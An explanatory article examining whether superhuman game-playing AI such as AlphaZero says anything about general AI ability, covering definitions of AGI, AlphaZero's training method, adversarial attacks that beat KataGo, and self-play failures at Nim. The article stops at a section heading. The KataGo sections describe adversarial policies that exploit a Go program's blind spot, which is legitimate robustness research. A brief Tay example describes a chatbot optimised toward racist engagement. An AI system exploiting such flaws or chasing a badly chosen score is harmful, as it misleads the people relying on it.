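# Superhuman AI in domains with unlimited training data, and what it implies for general ability

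## The claim and the terms it depends on

Computer programs play chess, Go and several forms of poker better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successors became stronger still without studying human games. They learned by playing millions of games against themselves while a computer scored the games.

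Few human activities allow practice of this kind. Many people therefore treat the games as a special case. Where a computer cannot manufacture practice and mark it, they argue, AI stays limited, so nobody should infer from a program's mastery of Go that machines will one day outperform people at everything. People usually put this as a single claim, but it contains three statements:

- (a) Unlimited scored practice is enough to produce superhuman skill.
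- (b) Skill gained in this way does not spread to other tasks.
- (c) Most valuable tasks lack such practice, so the overall ability of AI systems stays bounded.

The conclusion needs both (b) and (c). If skill spread from games and mathematics to medicine or management, a shortage of practice in those fields would matter much less. And if someone found a way to manufacture practice for nearly everything, skill would not have to spread, because developers could train each ability separately. Most people on either side grant (a), though "enough" is a strong word, because a program can practise for ever against opponents that never try a certain kind of attack. (c) also rests on an unstated assumption that practice is necessary for superhuman skill, which might not be true even if practice is enough.

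Board games test (a) most directly. Researchers can test (b) by training a system on one game and evaluating it on something else, or by giving it a game it wasn't trained on. Forecasting and persuasion are relevant to (c) because nobody can rerun an election a million times to produce training data. Mathematics is relevant to both (a) and (c) because it is valuable work and a computer can check at least some of the answers.

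### Practice that a computer can generate and score

Most of these programs learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to a higher score become more likely. In self-play, the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as fast as it does and the games stay hard enough for it to keep learning.

The practice comes from two other pieces of software, a simulator and a verifier. A simulator computes what happens after each action, so mistakes do no harm outside the computer, just as trainee pilots can crash safely in a flight simulator. A verifier automatically checks whether an answer or outcome is correct. A combination lock is a mechanical verifier because it opens for the right number, no matter how someone found it. In chess, one short program can do both jobs because the rules determine which moves are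 legal and which positions are checkmate.

Transfer is improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. For example, a pianist who takes up the organ starts well ahead of a beginner. Sample efficiency is how little practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one learner driver passes the test after twenty hours of practice and another after sixty, an examiner who sees only the test can't tell which of them needed less practice.

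An unbounded-data domain is one in which a computer can generate fresh practice and score it correctly, as often as anyone wants. This requires exact rules, automatic scoring, and repetition that takes little time and money. Chess meets all three conditions, but most work meets only one or two. Doctors can score a drug trial quite objectively, but each trial takes years. A computer can write a thousand short stories in a few hours, but no program can reliably pick out the best one. A robot can practise folding laundry in a simulator indefinitely, but simulated cloth does not crease quite like real cloth, so the robot gets good at a slightly different task.

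The claim also depends on the word "correctly", because a faulty verifier supplies unlimited practice at the wrong thing, and more practice makes the problem worse. If a school marked essays with a program that rewarded length, its pupils would learn to write long essays.

### Narrow and general ability

Whether skill spreads is a question about narrow and general ability, and people draw the line between them in different places. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates a system on two scales. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

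| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
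| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | none; this would be artificial superintelligence |

These placings are approximate, and the general column describes the chatbots of September 2023, whose successors are much stronger. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it can be at Level 1 overall while writing short essays at Level 2. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

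AlphaZero and Stockfish, in the bottom row, play board games. AlphaFold, in the same row, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It learned mainly from a finite archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and no simulator could have produced and scored new ones at will. Morris and colleagues nevertheless place it above the world's top scientists at this one task. So superhuman skill doesn't strictly require an unbounded-data domain, and a shortage of generated practice doesn't by itself establish that ability stays bounded. But AlphaFold is only one example, and protein folding has an unusually exact score.

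Some definitions of narrow AI rule out transfer. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building general AI systems, defines narrow AI as excelling in its domain while lacking general intelligence or transfer learning ability. That definition makes (b) true of every narrow system, so no experiment could count against (b). Morris and colleagues define narrowness only by the scope of the tasks. Their definition is more useful here because it leaves (b) open to evidence.

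Morris and colleagues' division of systems into narrow and general is still crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed several grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, records their objection that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a yes-or-no property. The objection matters for transfer because systems with very different ranges can get the same label. AlphaZero's method mastered chess, shogi and Go. A system that mastered three hundred games, plus some of the skills that games resemble, would have a far wider range but might still be classed as narrow.

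Two loosely used terms describe systems at the far end of both scales. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one far better than humans at virtually all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, defines both a little more precisely. Under its definitions, an AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report explicitly excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each excels in a single domain.

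Behind these informal definitions stands a formal one, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle run:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable tasks μ, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score on task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks weigh more. Nobody can calculate this sum because K is uncomputable, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as an illustration. It still helps here because it shows that Go is one term in an infinite sum, so perfect play at Go raises the total by very little unless the same agent also does better at other tasks.

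### Superhuman compared with whom

In chess, the meaning of "superhuman" is clear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) puts the best chess program of 2024 at 3643 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and the human peak at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Under the Elo formula, a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the program's 761-point lead gives 98.8%. Nobody doubts that the program would win, but the exact figure is uncertain because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, and people earn theirs against people.

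In other cases, whether a system counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Exceptional, one level below Superhuman. Shah and colleagues cite Deep Blue as an early superhuman system, and Genewein and colleagues say the same of AlphaGo. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote all three papers. The inconsistency is not serious, since "better than the champion in one match" and "better than every human" are different standards, and the programs met them at different dates. But it shows that the word "superhuman" is imprecise unless the standard is stated.

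Whether a program counts as superhuman can depend on whether it is compared with the average person, the best person or a team with tools. A translation program that does better than most bilingual adults is far better than the average person, who speaks no second language well. But it is worse than the best literary translators, and further still below a publishing house with editors, dictionaries and a month to spend. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, and suggest that the answer should depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they think a human driver without any modern safety aids is a poor comparison, because real drivers have them.

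Genewein and colleagues choose the hardest comparison, which is with a large group of experts. By their definition, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field, who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people with better technology are more capable, and without a limit, a large enough group could build a superintelligence and use it to match any machine. A program that beat every individual at every task could still fall short of this bar. It is therefore easier to argue that game-playing programs don't foreshadow ASI under this definition than under the one in "Levels of AGI", which uses individuals for comparison.

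The choice of opponents also matters in another way. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) asks whether a hypothetical Deep Blue that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur is good at chess. Burden separates performance, the score on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability that explains such scores and should not change when the mix of opponents does. A high average score can hide a whole class of games that the program loses. The human side of the comparison is often weak too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the levels framework, finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

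### Chollet's case against measuring skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that even when a program wins a clean comparison, the result reveals little about its intelligence. Skill at a task depends heavily on what a system starts with (its priors) and how much practice it gets (its experience), and developers control both. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, they can produce as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system would cope with anything they had not prepared it for. Deep Blue got a good deal of its strength from chess knowledge that its engineers put in by hand, while AlphaZero got its strength from experience.

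Chollet proposed to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure compares the skill a system gains across a range of tasks with the built-in knowledge and experience it had, and gives more credit for tasks that are further from its training. If two learner drivers start from the same point and reach the same standard, the one who needs fewer hours ranks higher. Someone who learns to play a decent game of Go in a few dozen evenings may likewise rank above a program that needed millions of games, even if the program would always beat them. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run tests in this spirit, defines AGI as matching the efficiency with which people learn. It rejects the popular definition, automating most economically valuable work, as a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence.

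Anyone who makes this argument accepts (a), at least where practice really is unlimited. The argument supports less about transfer than people often conclude from it. If practice is enough to reach a given chess rating, that rating is not evidence for or against general intelligence. Finding out whether the program has it requires testing the program on other tasks.

Chollet's argument also leaves (c) untouched. If a developer trained a system to superhuman skill at every task that anyone cares about, one task at a time, the result could be rather unintelligent by Chollet's measure. Morris and colleagues, who judge systems by what they can do and not how they do it, would have to call it something very close to superintelligence. The two views do agree that learning new skills matters. Morris and colleagues consider it essential to generality because nobody can optimise a system in advance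 for every possible use, so even this system would eventually face a task it had not been trained for.

### Whether human level is a ceiling

Shah and colleagues, who wrote Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, take the opposing view as a working assumption. They assume there is "no human ceiling", meaning that progress will not stop once an AI system matches the most capable human at a task. They give three reasons. First, programs already outperform people at several tasks, including chess, Go, shogi and protein folding. Second, AI development has moved from single-purpose programs toward flexible ones, chiefly language models, which are neural networks first trained to predict text. Third, they looked for a principled argument that progress must stop at human level and found none, though they concede that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal". They add that many of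 the superhuman systems work quite differently from human players, so there is no obvious reason for human ability to be the limit.

A defender of the three-part claim can accept nearly all of this. The list of superhuman tasks relies heavily on games with unlimited practice, so it mostly supports (a). The trend toward generality is better evidence against (b) and (c), but in early 2025 it was more a trend toward handling a wider range of tasks than toward higher performance on each. The strongest general system that Shah and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o1, reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions, and they judged such systems well below human experts on many other tasks. General systems have since improved. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI. Even if no barrier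 exists in principle, AI systems may still lack enough practice.

A different argument does reach (c), because it does not require superhuman skill at any single task. Shah and colleagues point out that automating what people can already do, and running it at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. Genewein and colleagues explain that this is because operators can copy a digital system exactly, with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware and pool the experience of all the copies. They think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. They expect diminishing returns or computing power to set the limit, and self-generated data might ease any shortage of training material.

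How much copies help depends on the work. A company with a million tireless copies of a competent programmer could test every module of a large product overnight, faster than any human team. But on a question that needs better judgement than the original had, identical copies may all make the same mistake.

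## AlphaZero and superhuman play from the rules alone

The best evidence for claim (a), that unlimited scored practice is enough to produce superhuman skill, comes from a series of board-game programs, each of which relied less on human players than the one before.

Deep Blue relied the most on human chess knowledge. According to Quanta Magazine, IBM's engineers built centuries of chess wisdom into a formula. Programs of this type score a position on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and strong human players helped choose the features and how much each should count. The program then quickly searches many moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best score against the best replies. Chess programs worked this way for another two decades and far surpassed human level, but adapting one to play a different game well would have taken a lot of work.

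The approach failed in Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody could write rules of thumb that judged Go positions well, so a program had to learn to judge them. AlphaGo did this with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then improved it through self-play. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

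The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that it started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0, under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

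AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. MuZero followed two years later. AlphaZero uses the exact rules to look ahead, while MuZero uses a learned model of the game. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at the three board games and outperformed earlier systems on Atari video games. Its practice games still ran in software that applied the real rules and kept score, so MuZero needed a domain with unlimited training data as much as AlphaZero did. More recently, QZero, the subject of *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), learns Go through self-play with an algorithm that doesn't need a model of the game to improve its moves.

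### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position once and gives a first impression:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, f_θ is the network, and θ is all its adjustable numbers. The output p lists a probability for each move, and p_a is the probability of move a. The output v is the network's predicted result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale where a win is +1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1. Before training, θ is random, so neither output is useful.

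The search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, improves on this first impression. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running 800 short simulations before each practice move. Every simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree. At each position s, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move at first sight.
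- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already taken the move.
- Σ_b N(s, b) is the total of these counts over every move b available in the position.
- Q(s, a) is the average of the values v that those simulations brought back.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has barely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits, so in a long search Q outweighs the network's initial rating.

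Suppose that a position has three legal moves, that c_puct is 1, and that the search has run nine simulations from this position. The square root of nine is 3, which gives these scores:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 3 / 7 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 3 / 3 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 3 / 2 = 0.15 | −0.05 |

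The tenth simulation therefore takes move B, even though the network ranked A higher. It continues down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the search includes the value in the average of every move along the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. If the value is −0.6 for the player choosing among A, B and C, the average for B drops from 0.30 to 0. Its total falls to 0.24, and the next simulation goes back to A. If the value is +0.6, the average for B rises to 0.40 and the search stays with B.

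After 800 simulations, the program converts the visit counts into new probabilities, π. With 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C, π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. During practice, the program picks moves at random with these probabilities and adds some noise to the network's suggestions, so that the games vary and it sometimes tries unlikely moves. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits.

When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is again +1, 0 or −1. The program stores each position from the game together with its π and z, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss:

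l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong result. The second penalises it for giving low probability to moves that the search gave high probability, and is smallest when p equals π. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, ‖θ‖², multiplied by a small constant, c. It keeps those numbers from growing too large, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

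In the example, suppose the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 1.09 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.75 if they matched the search exactly. Training slightly adjusts the network in that direction, using thousands of positions at a time. The adjusted network then guides the next games, and the cycle repeats until training ends.

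### Why it does not stop at human level

A program that learns by copying people also copies their mistakes, and training penalises it for finding a better move than the human did. Silver and colleagues tested this by training a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human Go games. The second network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

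In self-play, the training target improves along with the program. Suppose a chess player writes down the first move that comes to mind, thinks for half an hour, and then practises until the first instinct matches the conclusion. In the next game, the player starts from a better instinct, so half an hour of thought leads further. AlphaZero's search plays the role of that half-hour. It usually chooses better moves than the network alone, whatever level the network has reached, so the network always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate without needing a human one.

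AlphaGo Zero needed search to reach superhuman strength. Its 40-day network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and well below the version that beat Lee Sedol, which rated 3,739. With five seconds of search per move, the same network rated 5,185.

The final result of each game keeps the network and the search from reinforcing each other's errors indefinitely. The search relies on the network's judgement of positions, so if the network overrated a certain type of attack, the search would overrate it too. But the result comes from the rules, so a player who keeps choosing the attack and losing produces thousands of positions marked −1, which bring the predicted value down. This correction works only for positions that come up in practice, and people have since found strange strategies that beat strong self-taught Go programs.

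Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that each round of training produces a stronger player. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it could generate practice games. AlphaZero dropped this check and updated a single network continually, and DeepMind still got similar results in every run. The evidence that repeated training keeps improving the player is experimental, but strong for these games.

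No program can improve beyond perfect play. *Truth from Zero* (2017) finds that the programs lead the best humans by more than 1,500 Elo points in Go and shogi but by less than 700 in chess, probably in part because the best chess is already close to perfect. Many experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side errs, and even a perfect player can't gain many points from opponents who usually draw. The size of a superhuman lead therefore depends partly on how far human play is from perfect.

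### Training and results

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, presented the full results in *Science* in December 2018. During training, 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, generated the practice games, and 16 newer ones adjusted the network. In matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

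| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| Program to overtake | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol |
| Time to overtake it | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Final opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
| Final result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

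Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, both examined far more positions per second than AlphaZero. In chess, Stockfish examined about 60 million and AlphaZero only 60,000, because AlphaZero's network directed its search to the few moves worth examining. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time.

The first chess match had been less convincing. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, with a fixed minute for each move. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* recalls complaints that AlphaZero had a supercomputer and that the test had crippled Stockfish. For the *Science* paper, DeepMind used a normal tournament clock and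 the processor set-up of the computer championship. AlphaZero also won extra matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings. The two programs need different kinds of chip, so no comparison can be perfectly fair, but this matters little for (a), since both were far stronger than any human.

The Go result also needs qualification because AlphaZero's opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and DeepMind didn't report a match against the much stronger version trained for 40 days. In a Go forum discussion titled *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, Uberdude estimated from the published ratings that AlphaZero was weaker than both the 40-day version and AlphaGo Master. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), called the system the strongest player in history at each game, but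 the published matches don't support that claim for Go.

Sources also disagree about the number of Go games used in training. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Yamashita (2019) pointed out that the preprint gives 21 million games and 34 hours of training, while the final version gives 140 million games and 13 days. The main text of the *Science* paper also gives 13 days, so the later figures are the ones to use.

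A professional who played three games a day for 50 years would complete 54,750 games. AlphaZero's 140 million Go games equal about 2,557 such careers. It passed human level about a tenth of the way through training, when it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. If the games were spread evenly, that was after roughly 270 careers' worth. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used about 90 careers' worth of games.

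These numbers make the program a very slow learner by Chollet's measure. Its practice was even more extensive than they suggest, since every move in those games involved 800 simulations. Human professionals, however, learn from teachers and books that pass on what players worked out over thousands of years, while AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover that knowledge. It found many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that no professional had known, but it was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners.

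When training data is unlimited, poor sample efficiency only increases the compute needed. Five thousand chips can play 2,557 careers' worth of Go in under two weeks.

### A general method and a general system

In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues report training a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, starting from random weights each time. DeepMind's announcement described AlphaZero less precisely, as a single system that taught itself all three. The chess network can't take a Go position as input because it takes an 8-by-8 board, while the Go network takes a 19-by-19 board. Their outputs also differ in size, since the chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves and the Go network to 362.

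AlphaZero is therefore a general method, which developers can apply to many tasks to produce a separate specialist for each, rather than a general system, which is a single trained system that performs many tasks. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. That generality belongs to the method, since each of the three networks is as narrow as Deep Blue.

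The AlphaZero results are almost no evidence for or against (b), the claim that skill gained through practice doesn't spread. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and started the shogi training from scratch, so nothing learned from chess could help with shogi, a related game. To measure transfer, DeepMind would have had to start the shogi training from the chess network and check whether it needed fewer games. The published work doesn't include this test.

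The results say more about (c), the statement that most valuable tasks lack such practice, because they show what developers must supply before they can reuse the method. Silver and colleagues listed everything specific to a game that they had given AlphaZero:

- the complete rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move and to score finished games
- a layout of inputs and outputs that fits the board and the pieces
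- the typical number of legal moves, which sets the amount of noise
- a maximum length for games.

AlphaZero's developers also adjusted the schedule that controls how fast the network learns. This list is short compared with the decades of hand-tuning behind a traditional chess program, but its first item provides both a simulator and a verifier, which most occupations lack.

The three games are also similar in structure. In each, two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and one side's gain is the other's loss. DeepMind suggested that the method might master any game with no hidden information. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that AI systems with very high skill at one task often fail when the task changes even slightly, and called AlphaZero a step towards solving that problem. It is a step in that the same algorithm worked under three sets of rules,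 although none of the trained networks had to handle a change of rules.

### Doubts about leaving the game board

Several researchers questioned in 2018 how far the method would go. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that he wasn't sure AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, because "Games are a very, very unusual thing." He was most concerned about choosing the score that a system learns to maximise. Chess has an obvious score, but a self-driving car must weigh speed, the law and human life against each other, and someone has to express that trade-off as a number. His example of a badly chosen score was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to engage people on Twitter. Racist insults turned out to engage them best, and Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day.

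Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that most real-world strategic situations involve hidden information. In a negotiation, neither side knows the other's limits, so a program can't simply calculate forward from the current position. This was a fair objection to AlphaZero's search but not to self-play in general, since Brown had helped write a program that learned poker by playing against itself and had already beaten four professionals.

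Cost was another concern. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, said in Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs". Few research groups could afford even one training run. Cheaper chips could ease that problem, but they would not help with a task that has no agreed score.

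Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaZero's lead engineers, was more hopeful. He told the same magazine that the method might help find how molecules interact, for new medicines, or guide a mathematician through the steps of a proof. These examples differ in the respect that worried Domingos, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, while a new medicine still has to go through slow trials in patients. DeepMind later applied AlphaZero's method to proofs.

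## Self-play failures in Go and Nim

Go and Nim are both unbounded-data domains, yet programs trained by self-play have serious weaknesses in both.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed frozen while the adversary played against it and learned only from the adversary's own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way AlphaZero does. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

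Wang and colleagues started the untrained adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little about winning if it lost every game. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more before each move.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo's network sometimes passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But when they trained a new adversary against the patched program, it found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. It also beat the unpatched version, at every search setting they tried:

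| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it runs 4,096 simulations per move. At 10 million simulations, one move takes over an hour on a fast home computer. The last two win rates are rough because each comes from only 50 games. Still, more search clearly helps KataGo but doesn't solve the problem.

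In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling the last such point. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but fails to detect the danger. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often predicts the loss only one move before the capture.

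The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. If it had simply become better at Go than KataGo, it would not lose to amateurs.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and experienced amateur, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other people have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

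### Attempts to repair it

The obvious fix is to train the AI on the positions it misplays. In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started with the attack already under way, which made up 0.08% of training games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

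For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, and a large ring of stones doesn't fit inside one patch. For the third defence, they therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly.

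| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice from attack positions | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

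The defences made attacks harder. The elongated ring attack, for example, won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 simulations. But new attacks still took fairly little compute. The adversary behind that attack used less than 5% of the compute spent on its target, and the final adversary of the arms race used 26%. To a human player, the new rings are minor variations on the old one and no harder to defend against. The trained programs handled the rings they had practised against but not the variations.

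*ResTNet* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The network significantly reduced the ring adversary's average success rate, which had been 70.44%, but Tseng and colleagues note that a hybrid of this kind still misjudged some ring positions.

### Nim, where anyone can check the moves

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so nobody can measure how often KataGo falls short of it. In Nim, a short calculation finds the best move in any position. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

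To find the best move, write each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2, even | 1, odd | 2, even |

A player wins at Nim by leaving an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only the twos column is odd, and the only move that fixes it is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. The opponent then has to change exactly one heap, so at least one column becomes odd again.

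The first player can always restore the balance. Some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns makes it smaller, so the move is legal. If the opponent takes three counters from the heap of 5, leaving 1, 4 and 2, all three columns are odd. The first player then takes one counter from the heap of 4, which flips its digits from 100 to 011. The heaps are now 1, 3 and 2, and every column is even. The empty board is also even in every column, so the player who keeps restoring the balance takes the last counter.

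Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Their boards started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added heaps of 11 and 13. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*. The program's ability to tell winning positions from losing ones fell sharply as the board grew:

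| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | a little over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the program judged positions no better than a coin toss, and its first choice of move was hardly better than a random one. Go has roughly 10^172 positions, so this failure isn't due to the sheer size of the game. Extra search didn't help much either. The seven-heap opening has three winning moves, and more than four million simulations failed to single one out. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of 9 as one of the three, but the rule above gives three counters. The two moves they list correctly each got about 1% of the simulations or less.)

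The program also misjudged some positions on the five-heap board. In the opening position, its network gave 97.9% probability to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of 9. With two counters missing from the heap of 7, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. But the network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses, and the search hadn't found the right move after four million simulations.

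### Why parity is hard to learn

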